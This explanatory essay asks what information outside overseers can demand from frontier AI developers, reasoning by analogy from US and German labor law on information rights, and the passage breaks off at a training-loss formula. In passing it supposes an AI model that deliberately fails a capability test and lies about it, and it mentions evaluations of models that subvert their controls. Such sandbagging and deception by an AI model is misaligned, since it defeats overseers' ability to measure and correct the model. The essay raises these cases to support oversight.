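# What information external overseers of AI developers are entitled to demand

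## Overseers, developers and what it means to be entitled to information

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose models, which can write, reason and carry out tasks on almost any subject. An overseer is any person or body outside a developer that checks its models or conduct, such as a government official, a hired auditor or a university researcher.

An overseer's assessment is limited by the information behind it, most of which the developer holds. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. When developers give further access, they typically do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. So it matters what an overseer can insist on seeing and when the developer may refuse.

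Labor law has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. An American employer must give a union the information it needs to represent the workers, and decades of cases have established when a request is relevant and when confidentiality excuses a refusal. That reasoning applies to AI only by analogy, because no union case determines what an AI developer must disclose to a regulator or an evaluator.

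### Who the overseers are

Legislation gives a public regulator the job of finding out whether developers have broken the law and enforcing it against them. Public money usually funds this work. The European Commission has this role for general-purpose models in the European Union. In Illinois, which enacted a law on the most capable ("frontier") models in July 2026, the attorney general has this role and, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, is the only official who can enforce the law.

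Government testing institutes also spend public money, but their work is closer to research than to law enforcement. The main examples are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their governments set them up to find out what new models can do, ideally before release. Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes' testing has found safety problems that developers then fixed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's arrangements with both institutes as voluntary agreements.

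A statutory auditor is one that the law requires a developer to have. Illinois is the first American state to require one. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state's act makes developers retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The audit duty begins in 2028, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that most of the act's obligations fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The developer picks the auditor and, on the ordinary meaning of "retain", pays it, much as a listed company hires the accountants who check its books, but the statute determines what the auditor examines.

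When an evaluator works under contract, the agreement determines what it investigates. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against the people who run them, is one such evaluator. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the training and controls meant to govern their behavior.

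Who pays for this work is less settled. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has said it takes no funding from the leading developers (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). By contrast, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, though Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled funding system. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, proposes that, at a minimum, developers should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.

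Nobody appoints outside researchers. A university or a grant pays their salaries, they choose what to investigate, and they usually study the product the developer sells.

Who funds an overseer is a poor guide to what information it can demand. A testing institute funded entirely by taxes can still depend on a developer's consent, while an auditor paid by the developer may be there because the law requires it.

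### What there is to see

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model can break into computer networks. The model is a very large mathematical function that computes a response to text, images or sound. The overseer can test this ability by having the model attack a practice network. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may lack the skill or may have learned in training to refuse.

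A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. An overseer with the weights could train the model a little further to remove its refusals, then repeat the attack to see how capable the model is without them. The overseer could also check whether the model under test is the one customers will get. This matters because a model may change significantly in the last weeks before release, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

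Activations are the temporary numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. Researchers can build detectors that read them, and Charnock and colleagues mention "lying" and "honesty" among the internal patterns they can identify. In the hacking test, a detector might flag the pattern for lying as the model reports that it found no way to break in.

A training run sets a model's weights. The developer repeatedly gives the model data or tasks, scores its output and adjusts those numbers, often for months. Records of the run could show that the practice network was one of the training tasks, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

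A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in its training. With a series of them, the overseer could see when the hacking skill appeared, or catch behavior that later training covered up. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents, such as one involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development.

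The chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. Developers often hide this reasoning from users. It might contain the right password followed by a plan to fail the test on purpose.

An evaluation is any procedure that measures a model or the organization running it. The practice-network test is one, and the developer will have run others. An overseer could learn from those, for example, that the model broke into the network on three of ten internal attempts when the published report mentions only a failure.

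Four terms describe how much of this an overseer gets. With black-box access, an overseer can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access includes the model's weights and activations. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made and used the model, such as training data, code, internal test results and logs.

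(Usage varies at the edges. Charnock and colleagues count a partial view of activations as grey-box, and they put raw chains of thought and earlier checkpoints under black-box, where the evaluator still cannot look inside.)

### What an entitlement is

An overseer is entitled to information when the developer has a legal or contractual duty to supply it. Refusing then breaches that duty, unless a recognized defense excuses the refusal. A developer with no such duty is free to refuse, though refusing may be unwise or look bad.

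The underlying distinction comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations. Hohfeld (1919), in *Fundamental Legal Conceptions*, separated a claim from a privilege. A claim always comes with somebody else's duty, so if X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, Y has a duty to stay off. A privilege is only the absence of a duty to do otherwise, and it obliges nobody else to help. In his example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell X that he may eat it if he can, but they do not agree to keep out of his way. X wrongs no one by eating the salad, and an owner who grips the dish so tightly that X cannot get at it does not wrong X.

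Quite a lot of access to AI models is by permission rather than by right. If a developer opens an account for a researcher and closes it the next morning, the researcher has lost something useful but has no legal complaint, unless a contract promised that the account would stay open.

Most overseers with an entitlement, though, have something closer to a power than a standing claim to every file. A power is Hohfeld's term for the ability to change someone's legal position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of a ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, which creates a duty the midshipman didn't have before. An information request works in the same way, since the developer has no duty to send the regulator a particular test log until the regulator asks for it.

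Hohfeld's scheme also explains what a defense is. He treated the privilege against self-incrimination as the absence of a duty to testify. Similarly, a developer with a good confidentiality defense has no duty to disclose the protected item, although it may still owe the overseer some substitute.

Voluntary access is one of three things people often mistake for an entitlement. However, a "voluntary agreement" can be either a contract that the developer chooses to sign and is then bound by, or a statement of intent that it may drop at any time. Only the agreement's terms determine which it is.

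A legal duty to publish information does not by itself entitle readers to request more. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois act requires developers to disclose their safety practices publicly and to report significant incidents. That disclosure requirement does not entitle an engineer who doubts a published figure to demand the underlying data.

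On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also made a public pledge by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's controls work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", as quoted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

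A promise can give its recipient a moral claim, but a developer can narrow a pledge without breaching anything. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to embed outside evaluators with the access of an employee. The company signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise, though he thought they plausibly satisfied the accord. The assessors can hold OpenAI to any binding terms they signed in November, but the September pledge gives them nothing more to enforce.

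### The parts of an entitlement

Whoever drafts an entitlement has to settle eight matters, and silence on any of them tends to surface later as a dispute.

- Who may ask. A statute might name a single office, a contract a particular team.
- What the request may be for. An entitlement to inspect safety measures need not reach the training data.
- What triggers it. The Illinois audit comes round every year. Other triggers might be a new model, an accident or a suspicion that the developer has broken a rule.
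- How anyone judges relevance. The overseer may have to explain why it needs the material. Under a rule of presumptive relevance, the developer must supply certain kinds of information without any explanation.
- Which defenses exist. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything that bears on safety: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Both are reasons for keeping things from the public. Whether they justify keeping the same things from an overseer sworn to secrecy is a separate matter.
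- In what form the answer comes. For internal test results, Charnock and colleagues describe a range that runs from yes-or-no statements, through descriptions of the method, to full reports with transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation, a formal statement on which an evaluator can rely in public, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.
- Who may be told. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information and let METR disclose that it had done so.
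- What follows a refusal. For violations of the Illinois act, Latham & Watkins give civil penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Under a contract the evaluator might sue, or walk away.

A weakness in one part of an entitlement can undermine the rest. For example, an overseer with broad power to request information gains little from it if the developer can refuse without consequence.

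### One request from three overseers

If a regulator has statutory power to demand documents and requests all internal test results on an unreleased model, the developer has a duty to hand them over or point to a defense the statute recognizes. If it does neither, it faces whatever penalty the statute sets. The developer may still dispute whether the regulator needs all of the results or only those on hacking, but it cannot refuse to address the question.

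If an evaluator under contract sends the same request, what the developer owes depends on the agreement. If the agreement promises only internal results on hacking, the developer must share those, but sharing results on biological weapons remains voluntary. The evaluator can bring a contract claim if the developer breaks its promise, though suing the company that controls its access is unattractive. The contract may also forbid the evaluator to tell anyone what the results were.

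An academic may also ask for the results, but the developer has no duty to answer or to explain its silence. The academic cannot test the model directly either, because it is not on sale. Brundage and colleagues note that developers might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use only. The developer might still send the results out of goodwill or for the sake of its reputation. The academic would then have the same file as the regulator, but would not be entitled to the next one.

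## The union's right to information and the case for extending its reasoning

American unions have a right to information from employers, although the National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 law that governs dealings between most private employers and unions, does not mention one. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the act, inferred the right from the duty to bargain, and the courts came to agree.

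### From a duty to bargain to a duty to inform

Under section 8(a)(5) of the act, an employer that refuses to bargain collectively with its employees' representative commits an unfair labor practice, which the Board can order it to remedy. In 1947 Congress placed the same duty to bargain on unions, in section 8(b)(3), and defined it in section 8(d). Both sides must meet at reasonable times and "confer in good faith" about wages, hours and other terms of employment, but neither has to accept a proposal or make a concession.

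An employer could attend every meeting and still make the talks pointless by keeping the payroll secret. A union that doesn't know its members' pay or hours can't calculate what its own proposal would cost. Dau-Schmidt's *The Duty to Bargain in Good Faith*, a history of two leading cases, explains that by the early 1950s the Board and the courts had interpreted the duty to bargain to include supplying wage and hours data.

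It was less clear whether a union could also see the company's finances. In the Southern Saddlery case of 1950, an employer rejected even a nominal raise, saying it could not afford one, but offered no figures. The Board held that the employer had put up an "insurmountable barrier" to a successful negotiation. A year later the Board ruled against the Jacobs Manufacturing Company, which had refused a raise and called the decision a matter of business judgment. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that order but limited it. Jacobs had to produce whatever relevant information it had on whether it could afford the raise, but it did not have to prove that its decision was right or hand over any particular books.

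### Truitt and the claim that needed proof

The dispute that reached the Supreme Court began in Greensboro, North Carolina, where the Truitt Manufacturing Company employed about 150 people making structural steel. In August 1953 the Iron Workers union asked for a raise of ten cents an hour, and the company offered two and a half cents.

The company's lawyer, Dick Douglas, knew about Southern Saddlery and had told his side to let him do the talking and not to plead poverty. Dau-Schmidt, who interviewed Douglas half a century later, recounts that the union eventually wore down the company's president, W. B. Truitt. Truitt stood up and said, "If we give you that raise, we will go broke!", and the union's negotiators looked at each other and smiled.

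A five-day strike did not change the company's position. In September the union asked to have a certified public accountant examine the books, and Douglas answered that the company's finances were confidential and not a subject for bargaining. The union wrote again, accepting that it had no right to bargain over the finances but saying it needed to see them to decide whether to keep pressing for ten cents. The company refused again.

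The Board unanimously found that Truitt had failed to bargain in good faith and ordered it to substantiate its position. Douglas had argued that the company never claimed to be unable to pay, only that the raise would make it uncompetitive. The official who first heard the case dismissed this as semantics. But the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce the order, reasoning that good faith meant a sincere desire to reach agreement and that a bargainer did not have to prove everything he said. The court also worried that unions could use demands for financial records "as a club", since an employer might grant an unjustified raise to avoid opening its books.

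In May 1956 the Supreme Court sided with the Board by six votes to three in *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co*. Justice Hugo Black's opinion starts from the premise that claims made in good-faith bargaining should be honest. If an inability to pay is important enough to raise in bargaining, he wrote, it is "important enough to require some sort of proof of its accuracy". The Board may therefore treat an employer's refusal even to try to support such a claim as evidence of bad faith. Black traced the idea to a 1936 Board decision against an employer who pleaded poverty and would neither prove it nor let an independent party check it.

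The holding is narrow. The Court declined to say that every claim of inability to pay entitles employees to evidence, because each case depends on its facts. The Board had asked only for "reasonable proof", in a form that would not hold up the bargaining. Truitt had never objected to the order as too broad or too burdensome, so the Court did not decide those questions. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the three justices who disagreed, thought the Board had let a single fact decide the case when it should have looked at the company's conduct throughout the negotiation.

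Truitt never did open its books. By the time of the ruling the parties had already settled for two and a half cents, with the same again a year later. Douglas went on representing employers and took care that they never described themselves as unable to pay. (The company's brief to the Supreme Court had predicted that employers would evade the rule in just this way.)

The *Michigan Law Review* note *Labor Law* reports that in the Board's Pine Industrial decision, the employers had to hand over individual wage and employment information. They did not have to provide production and sales totals, because they had never claimed to be unable to meet the union's demands. A union gets wage data whatever the employer says, because it needs them to do its job, but the employer's finances generally become relevant once the employer relies on them.

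### When the union has to inform the employer

The duty to bargain also binds unions, and an employer eventually used the same reasoning to demand information from one. The Oakland Press, a daily newspaper in Pontiac, Michigan, depended on its pressroom union to refer extra workers. The union kept recommending regular employees at overtime rates. During negotiations in 1976, the company proposed requiring the union to supply people at ordinary pay, and asked for six months of data on how many had been available. It also asked for the union's current lists and an explanation of how the union handled requests for workers. The union refused to provide the information.

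An administrative law judge dismissed the company's complaint because the union had never said it was unable to supply such workers, so there was no claim to check. The Board reversed that decision in 1977. According to Ireland's note *Labor Law* (1979) in the *University of Dayton Law Review*, this was the first time the duty to furnish information had extended to a union.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Board in *Local 13, Detroit Newspaper Printing and Graphic Communications Union v. NLRB* (1979). The court noted that the data were "in the sole custody of the Union". Without them the company could not tell whether to stand by its proposal and risk a strike, modify it or give it up. The court also rejected the union's reading of *Truitt*. A claim of inability can make information relevant, but the company's need to evaluate a pending proposal was enough.

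So the duty to share information depends on who holds the facts and what the other side needs them for, not on who is the employer. Applied to AI, this reasoning would entitle developers to information too. A developer told that its model had failed a dangerous-capability test could reasonably ask the overseer for the transcripts and scoring method before deciding whether to fix the model or dispute the result.

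In *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), better known for its ruling on confidentiality, the Supreme Court described the employer's duty in general terms, as covering relevant information a union needs "for the proper performance of its duties". Those duties continue after the parties sign a contract. *Union Right to Information*, the United Steelworkers' guide for stewards, says they can request information to monitor compliance or to find out whether a grievance exists, which the Supreme Court's 1967 *Acme Industrial* decision allows. In a 2020 case about the Crozer-Chester Medical Center, the Third Circuit treated the employer's duty as long established.

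### The German works council

Germany's version of this right is in a statute, the Works Constitution Act, and belongs to the works council, a body that the employees of a workplace elect to represent them. In the English translation that the Federal Ministry of Justice provides, section 80 requires the employer to give the council comprehensive information in good time. The council can ask at any time for documents it needs for its duties. Where necessary, the employer must also make knowledgeable employees available to answer the council's questions, unless pressing operational needs rule this out. The act forbids anyone to obstruct those employees or penalize them for helping.

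The council can also call in outside experts. It ordinarily has to show that it needs one, but if it has to assess the introduction or use of AI to do its job, the act treats an expert as necessary. Haufe, a German legal publisher, prints the old and new wording side by side, and the version in force until June 2021 lacks the sentence on AI. The council still has to agree the details with the employer, but the employer can no longer object that the council could manage without an expert.

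These rights were still in force in July 2026, when the law firm Covington published *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects*. Covington adds that the employer must pay for the expert, that labor courts enforce the right to information, and that the European Union's AI Act separately requires employers to tell the council before using a high-risk AI system. In return, council members and their experts must not disclose trade secrets that the employer has expressly marked as confidential.

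Some of this may change, because the governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI. Covington expects reform proposals from employers and unions. In December 2026 their national federations agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on the role of co-determination, the council's right to share in certain decisions, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

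The German act is most useful to an argument about AI overseers because it gives the council a right to information for supervising the employer, whether or not anyone is negotiating. The first duty on the council's list is to see that the employer follows the laws, safety regulations and agreements that protect employees. However, the act deals with AI that an employer uses in its own workplace and gives no outsider a right to inspect a developer's model.

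### The argument for AI overseers

The extension to AI is an analogy, built here from the labor materials and not taken from a court or scholar who has applied them to AI. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The law, or the public, gives a body the task of checking a developer.
2. The body can't do that task without facts that only the developer holds.
3. So the task carries a right to those facts.

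Truitt suggests a second argument, that a developer claiming its model is safe should supply proof when an overseer asks for it.

The first premise is true of some overseers, such as the European Commission, the Illinois attorney general and that state's statutory auditors. It is much less clear how "the public" could assign a task without passing a law. A union gets its authority from a statute and usually an election too. The Iron Workers lost two votes at Truitt before they won the right to represent workers there. Nobody elects a university laboratory, and although public worry about AI may well make its work valuable, that worry doesn't distinguish the laboratory from anyone else who wants the information. The argument is safer if it relies only on law or a contract.

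How far the second premise holds depends on the task. Anyone with an account can check whether a commercial chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. Checking whether a company followed its own safety rules takes more access, and for that kind of work Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and records of how the company used its computing power. They add that access should depend on the particular audit and be proportional to the risk. That seems right, so the premise supports a right to the facts needed for a particular task, but not a general right to inspect the company.

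The second premise is stricter than labor law in one respect. USW lists excuses that the Board has rejected, including that the union could get the information from its own members. By the same reasoning, a regulator might still be entitled to ask for a test result that it could reconstruct after six months of outside work.

The weakest step in the argument is from needing information for a task to being entitled to it. Giving someone a task doesn't by itself put a duty on anyone else. A reporter assigned to write an account of a cabinet meeting needs the minutes, but the ministers don't have to provide them. The step worked in American labor law because the employer already owed the union a duty to bargain in good faith, and the Board only had to work out what that duty required. For the argument to work for AI, either the developer must already owe the overseer some cooperation, or the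 lawmakers who set the task must also have meant the overseer to have the means to do it.

A right to information is easy to infer where a statute requires a developer to undergo an audit, since a company that withholds the evidence has hardly undergone one. The inference is harder where a statute only tells an official to enforce the law. Officials enforce many laws with ordinary investigative powers, and if the legislature has listed some powers, a court may well read the list as complete. In that case, the argument is better made to legislators, as a reason to add the missing power to the law.

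### A developer's claim that its model is safe

The Truitt argument fits some safety claims better than others. Suppose a regulator proposes extra safeguards and the developer replies that they are unnecessary because its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. Much like W. B. Truitt, the developer is resisting a demand by relying on a fact that only it can easily check. The regulator could fairly ask which tests the developer ran, on which version of the model, and with what results.

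The labor cases also suggest how much to ask for. "Reasonable proof" would require the developer to show what it based its decision to release the model on. The developer would not have to provide the full training record or, following the Second Circuit's limit in the Jacobs case, prove that the decision was correct.

An advertisement that calls a model "safe and helpful" is less like the claim in Truitt, because the developer is not using it to resist a request from the overseer. The bargaining cases don't cover such a slogan, though consumer-protection law may.

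Developers could exploit the same weakness that Douglas did. If a claim of safety brings a duty to prove it, a careful developer will stop making the claim and say instead that it "has found no evidence" of dangerous abilities. An overseer could answer, as the official in Truitt did, that this is semantics, since the developer is using the sentence for the same purpose. A developer that says nothing is harder to deal with. The law can require a statement, as Illinois does for safety practices, but a legislature that wanted the Truitt rule for AI would also have to require developers to prove their statements on request.

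### Objections

Regulators don't bargain with developers, and they can impose a fine without the developer's agreement. A critic might therefore object to extending the American duty to disclose, which exists to help two parties reach a deal without a strike. Dau-Schmidt thinks this aim of industrial peace best explains Truitt. But labor law itself extends the right to information beyond bargaining. An American union can use it to police a contract it has already signed, and a German works council can use it to check that the employer is obeying the law. These uses protect the argument from function, but the American courts based the duty on good faith in bargaining, so some other rule has to oblige a developer to cooperate with a regulator.

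The objection that many overseers have no statutory task is correct, and it limits the argument. A contract evaluator's task can come from the contract. American law generally implies a duty of good faith in contracts, so a developer that hired an evaluator to answer a question and then hid the obvious evidence might be in breach. But courts are reluctant to use that duty to override express terms, and a developer can insist on terms that let it withhold the evidence. An academic has no such contract and would need new legislation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites one candidate, the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, and has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title. The bill could give academics a task only if it became law.

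Another difficulty is that most of the people an AI model might harm are neither its developers nor its overseers, and American labor law doesn't always help with requests for information about outsiders. OnLabor's *Today's News & Commentary* (2021) describes a Michigan nurses' union that asked a hospital about its partnership with Google, which involved sharing patient information. An advice memorandum from the Labor Board's general counsel (not a ruling by the Board) concluded that the hospital didn't have to answer, because the request was unrelated to the employment relationship. If AI overseers inherited that rule unchanged, they would lose access to much of the most important information.

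But the nurses lost because a union's job is to represent workers, and information about patients fell outside that job. The same test would allow a regulator whose job is to protect the public to ask about the public's safety. This reply is convincing for such a regulator, but less so for an evaluator whose contract restricts it to, say, cybersecurity. Harm to outsiders from some other cause would fall outside the evaluator's task, just as the patients' data fell outside the union's.

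The danger of leaks is more serious. A union that leaked Truitt's accounts would have harmed mainly Truitt, but if an overseer leaks the weights of a dangerous model, anyone who obtains them may be able to run it, and the copies can't be recalled. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that giving even internal auditors wider access to weights or training pipelines could lead to catastrophic misuse or threaten national security. The Truitt decision offers no guidance on this risk, because the company never claimed that disclosure would hurt it. The Board's own lawyer told the justices that the case would be different if a company could show such harm.

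Still, the danger depends greatly on what is shared. The same work on internal audit rates a company's governance documents as a low security risk and argues that withholding them makes an audit of its governance superficial. So the fear of leaked weights is a poor reason to withhold a safety committee's minutes. When material is sensitive, overseers can accept a duty of secrecy, as German works councils do, or work on the developer's premises.

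Technical tools can also help protect secrets. Brundage and colleagues describe trials by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trials used secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a computer chip, to protect both sides' secrets during the evaluation. As of January 2026, the trials had covered only small systems that were not in commercial use, so the objection still largely holds for the weights of the most capable models. It justifies tight conditions on access, and sometimes a substitute for access.

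### Auditors, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

A final question is why anyone should start from labor law when other fields already have professional inspectors. British company law, for example, gives a company's auditor the right to see its books at any time and to require explanations from its officers and employees. An auditor who can't get enough evidence has to say so in the audit opinion, which investors will read. US federal law lets examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, though what they learn is mostly confidential. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear power plants, whose owners have to give them office space and prompt access.

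Bank and nuclear inspection are in several ways closer models for AI oversight than collective bargaining is. An inspector's job is to find out whether a bank or plant is sound, not to negotiate with it. Inspection also exists largely to protect third parties, such as depositors and neighbors, and inspectors have long handled secrets that are dangerous or could move markets. Legislators wrote the inspectors' right to information into law, so nobody has to infer it from a phrase like "good faith".

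Inspectors can examine national banks and nuclear reactors partly because a bank needs a charter and a reactor needs a license, and inspection is a condition of both. The United States has not generally required a license to train an AI model. Accountants and bank examiners also have established standards to measure a company against, while AI evaluators are still developing theirs. A legislature could fairly easily give AI evaluators an inspector's powers, but it would need longer to create the licenses and standards that make those powers work.

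A legislature designing AI oversight from scratch should probably borrow more from bank examination than from collective bargaining. Labor law is more useful once an overseer has a general right to information and the developer disputes a particular request. For decades, unions have had to explain why they need specific information to employers with strong incentives to disagree, and the Board and the courts have decided which explanations were good enough. Bank examiners seldom have to explain why a particular file matters, because they may look at everything.

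## Relevance: which requests an overseer can justify

When an employer disputes a request for information, the union usually has to show only that the information would probably help it do its job. The leading case on this low threshold is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Acme Industrial Co.* (1967), a dispute about the removal of machines from a factory.

### The machines at Acme Industrial

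In April 1963, after a strike, Acme signed a contract with its workers' union. The company stated a general policy of not subcontracting its employees' normal work if that would cause layoffs. Workers who faced layoff or demotion because Acme moved equipment to another of its plants could usually follow the equipment and keep their seniority. In January 1964, the union noticed machines leaving the plant. The foremen said the company didn't have to answer questions because nobody had broken the contract.

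The union filed 11 grievances (formal complaints under the contract), and its president wrote to Acme to ask when each machine had left, how many had gone, where they were and whether Acme controlled that place, why it had moved them, and whether they were in production elsewhere. Acme refused to answer. The contract set a five-day limit for filing grievances, and the company said it had laid off or downgraded nobody in the five days before the letter.

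The Labor Board ordered Acme to supply the information. The Seventh Circuit refused to enforce the order because the contract left disputes about its meaning to an arbitrator. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying the Board had acted only on "the probability that the desired information was relevant" and would be useful to the union, and had not interpreted the contract. The Court called this a "discovery-type standard". Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit before trial when each side can demand documents from the other. Judges interpret relevance broadly at that stage because the issues are still unclear.

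Under this standard the union did not have to be right about its grievances. The Court accepted that the answers might defeat them, perhaps by showing that the machines had gone to the "junk heap". It counted that as an advantage, since the union could then drop the grievances without paying for an arbitration. In *Corson and Gruman Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (1987), the Fourth Circuit added that a union doesn't need a sound theory for its complaint.

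By the same reasoning, an AI overseer could ask for test logs without first showing that the developer had hidden a dangerous result, because the logs would be just as relevant if they cleared the developer.

### What needs no explanation and what does

Employers must supply some kinds of information without asking why the union wants them. The Seventh Circuit, as quoted in *Crowley Marine Services, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, called this information presumptively relevant because it is so central to the employer-employee relationship. The standard example is the pay of the workers a union represents, as in the Pine Industrial case.

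A union that requests information about other workers or other companies has to show why it is relevant. Crowley Marine employed San Francisco tankermen, who load and unload oil barges. In 1997 an oil company stopped hiring one of the barges and began using a tanker that a sister company of Crowley Marine staffed with members of another union. One tankerman lost his job. The tankermen's union learned of an arbitration decision about the tanker's crew and asked for a copy. Crowley Marine replied that a tanker's crew was no concern of a barge workers' union.

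The D.C. Circuit upheld the National Labor Relations Board's order that Crowley Marine give the union the decision. The union's contract barred the company from transferring union members' work to outsiders, and the decision might help the union judge whether that had happened. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit likewise found that Safeway's contract with the delivery company Instacart was relevant to a union enforcing its members' rights.

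After the Crozer-Chester hospitals in Pennsylvania agreed to sell their assets to another company, a union made a broader request, asking for the whole sale agreement. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the Board found only portions of it relevant but ordered the hospitals to produce all of it. The Third Circuit agreed that those portions were relevant but rejected the order to produce the whole agreement. Jackson Kelly's *Third Circuit Reminds Employers That Unions Can Review Portions of Asset Purchase* (2023) reports that the same court later held the hospitals' refusal to produce the relevant portions unlawful. The Michigan nurses who asked about their hospital's partnership with Google were less successful, because the Board's lawyers saw no link to their employment.

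An AI overseer has no members, so its closest equivalent to a union's request for members' wages is a request for information about whatever it has to check. An auditor that must check whether a developer follows its safety rules should not have to explain why it wants the rules, the results of the tests they require, incident reports, or proof that the developer tested the same model it sold. It should have to give a reason for requesting the developer's finances or its customers' names. Labor law developed its list of information that needs no justification case by case, but a statute or contract on AI could set one out from the start.

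Unreleased models are harder to classify. An internal model might be relevant to an auditor of released models if the developer used it to train or monitor one of them. The tanker in the Crowley Marine case was relevant for a similar reason, because it had replaced a barge that the union's members loaded. A developer could still say that unreleased models are irrelevant to the auditor, much as Crowley Marine said about the tanker. The auditor should have to point to the link between the models, and then the developer should have to answer the request.

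### Relevant, necessary and proportionate

Information is relevant if it would probably help with the overseer's task. It is necessary if the overseer can't do the task properly without it and nothing less intrusive would work. It is proportionate if its value to the task justifies the burden and risk of disclosing it.

The outcome of a case can depend on which standard is applied. The Board described the answers in Acme as "necessary" for the union to evaluate its grievances, but they weren't strictly necessary, because the union could have gone to arbitration and found out there where the machines were. The answers were certainly relevant, and also proportionate, since Acme could have given them in a short letter.

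Laws outside the labor field often use the stricter words. The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission request additional information that is "necessary" for assessing compliance. American discovery has also tightened since Acme, because the federal rule has required since 2015 that requests be "proportional to the needs of the case". A new AI law that promised overseers "discovery" without defining it might therefore give them less than the Court had in mind in 1967.

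To compare the standards, suppose that a statutory auditor has to check whether a developer followed its own safety rules. If a model can break into the practice network, the rules forbid its release without safeguards that stop customers from using it that way. The rules also require new tests whenever a model is markedly more capable than the last one. For that task, the three standards would give roughly these answers:

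| Request | Relevant? | Necessary? | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results for the released model | Yes, presumptively | Yes | Yes |
| Test results for an internal-only model | If the rules cover it or it is linked to the release | Yes, if relevant | Usually |
| Customers' conversations | Yes, if they concern hacking | A sample is enough | Not in bulk |
| Records of training loss | Probably, with an explanation | Doubtful | Yes, if kept confidential |
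| Board minutes on the release | Yes | Usually | Yes, for the relevant passages |
| The weights | Yes | Rarely as a copy | Not as a copy |

To check the release decision, the auditor has to know what the developer's tests had shown by the time the decision was made. The auditor's own tests on the released model would only show what the model can do now. The developer's results already exist, so sending them takes little work.

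With an internal-only model, the main dispute is about whether the requested information is relevant. If the auditor can show that it is, showing that it is also necessary is fairly easy, because outsiders can't test the model themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrates how little outsiders can do with a summary. It included a graph of capability scores, some for unnamed models. A forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and argued that a jump with one new family of models, followed by a moderate acceleration, also fitted the points quite well. But Anthropic had let METR share almost none of the data behind the graph, so readers could do little to test that explanation against METR's.

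Customers' conversations could show whether the safeguards work, but the auditor doesn't need millions of them. It could sample the conversations that the developer's filters flagged for hacking, and take a random sample of the rest to see what the filters missed. The developer could remove names from both samples. Handing over everything would expose the private affairs of people who have nothing to do with the audit.

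Board minutes may be the only record of what the directors knew when they approved the release. As with the Crozer-Chester sale agreement, the auditor should get the passages about that decision but not those about an unrelated acquisition.

The weights are relevant to measuring how well the model could hack if it didn't refuse, but the auditor could usually do that work on the developer's own computers. A copy might be more convenient, but that would hardly justify the risk of a leak. Under a test of relevance alone, the auditor would still be entitled to the copy. Labor law relies on a separate confidentiality defense to prevent that sort of result, and an AI law that borrowed labor law's low threshold for relevance would need either a similar defense or a requirement that requests be proportionate.

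### Training loss

Records of training loss are the hardest of the six to judge. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Loss measures how badly it predicts. For a text of N tokens, the formula is

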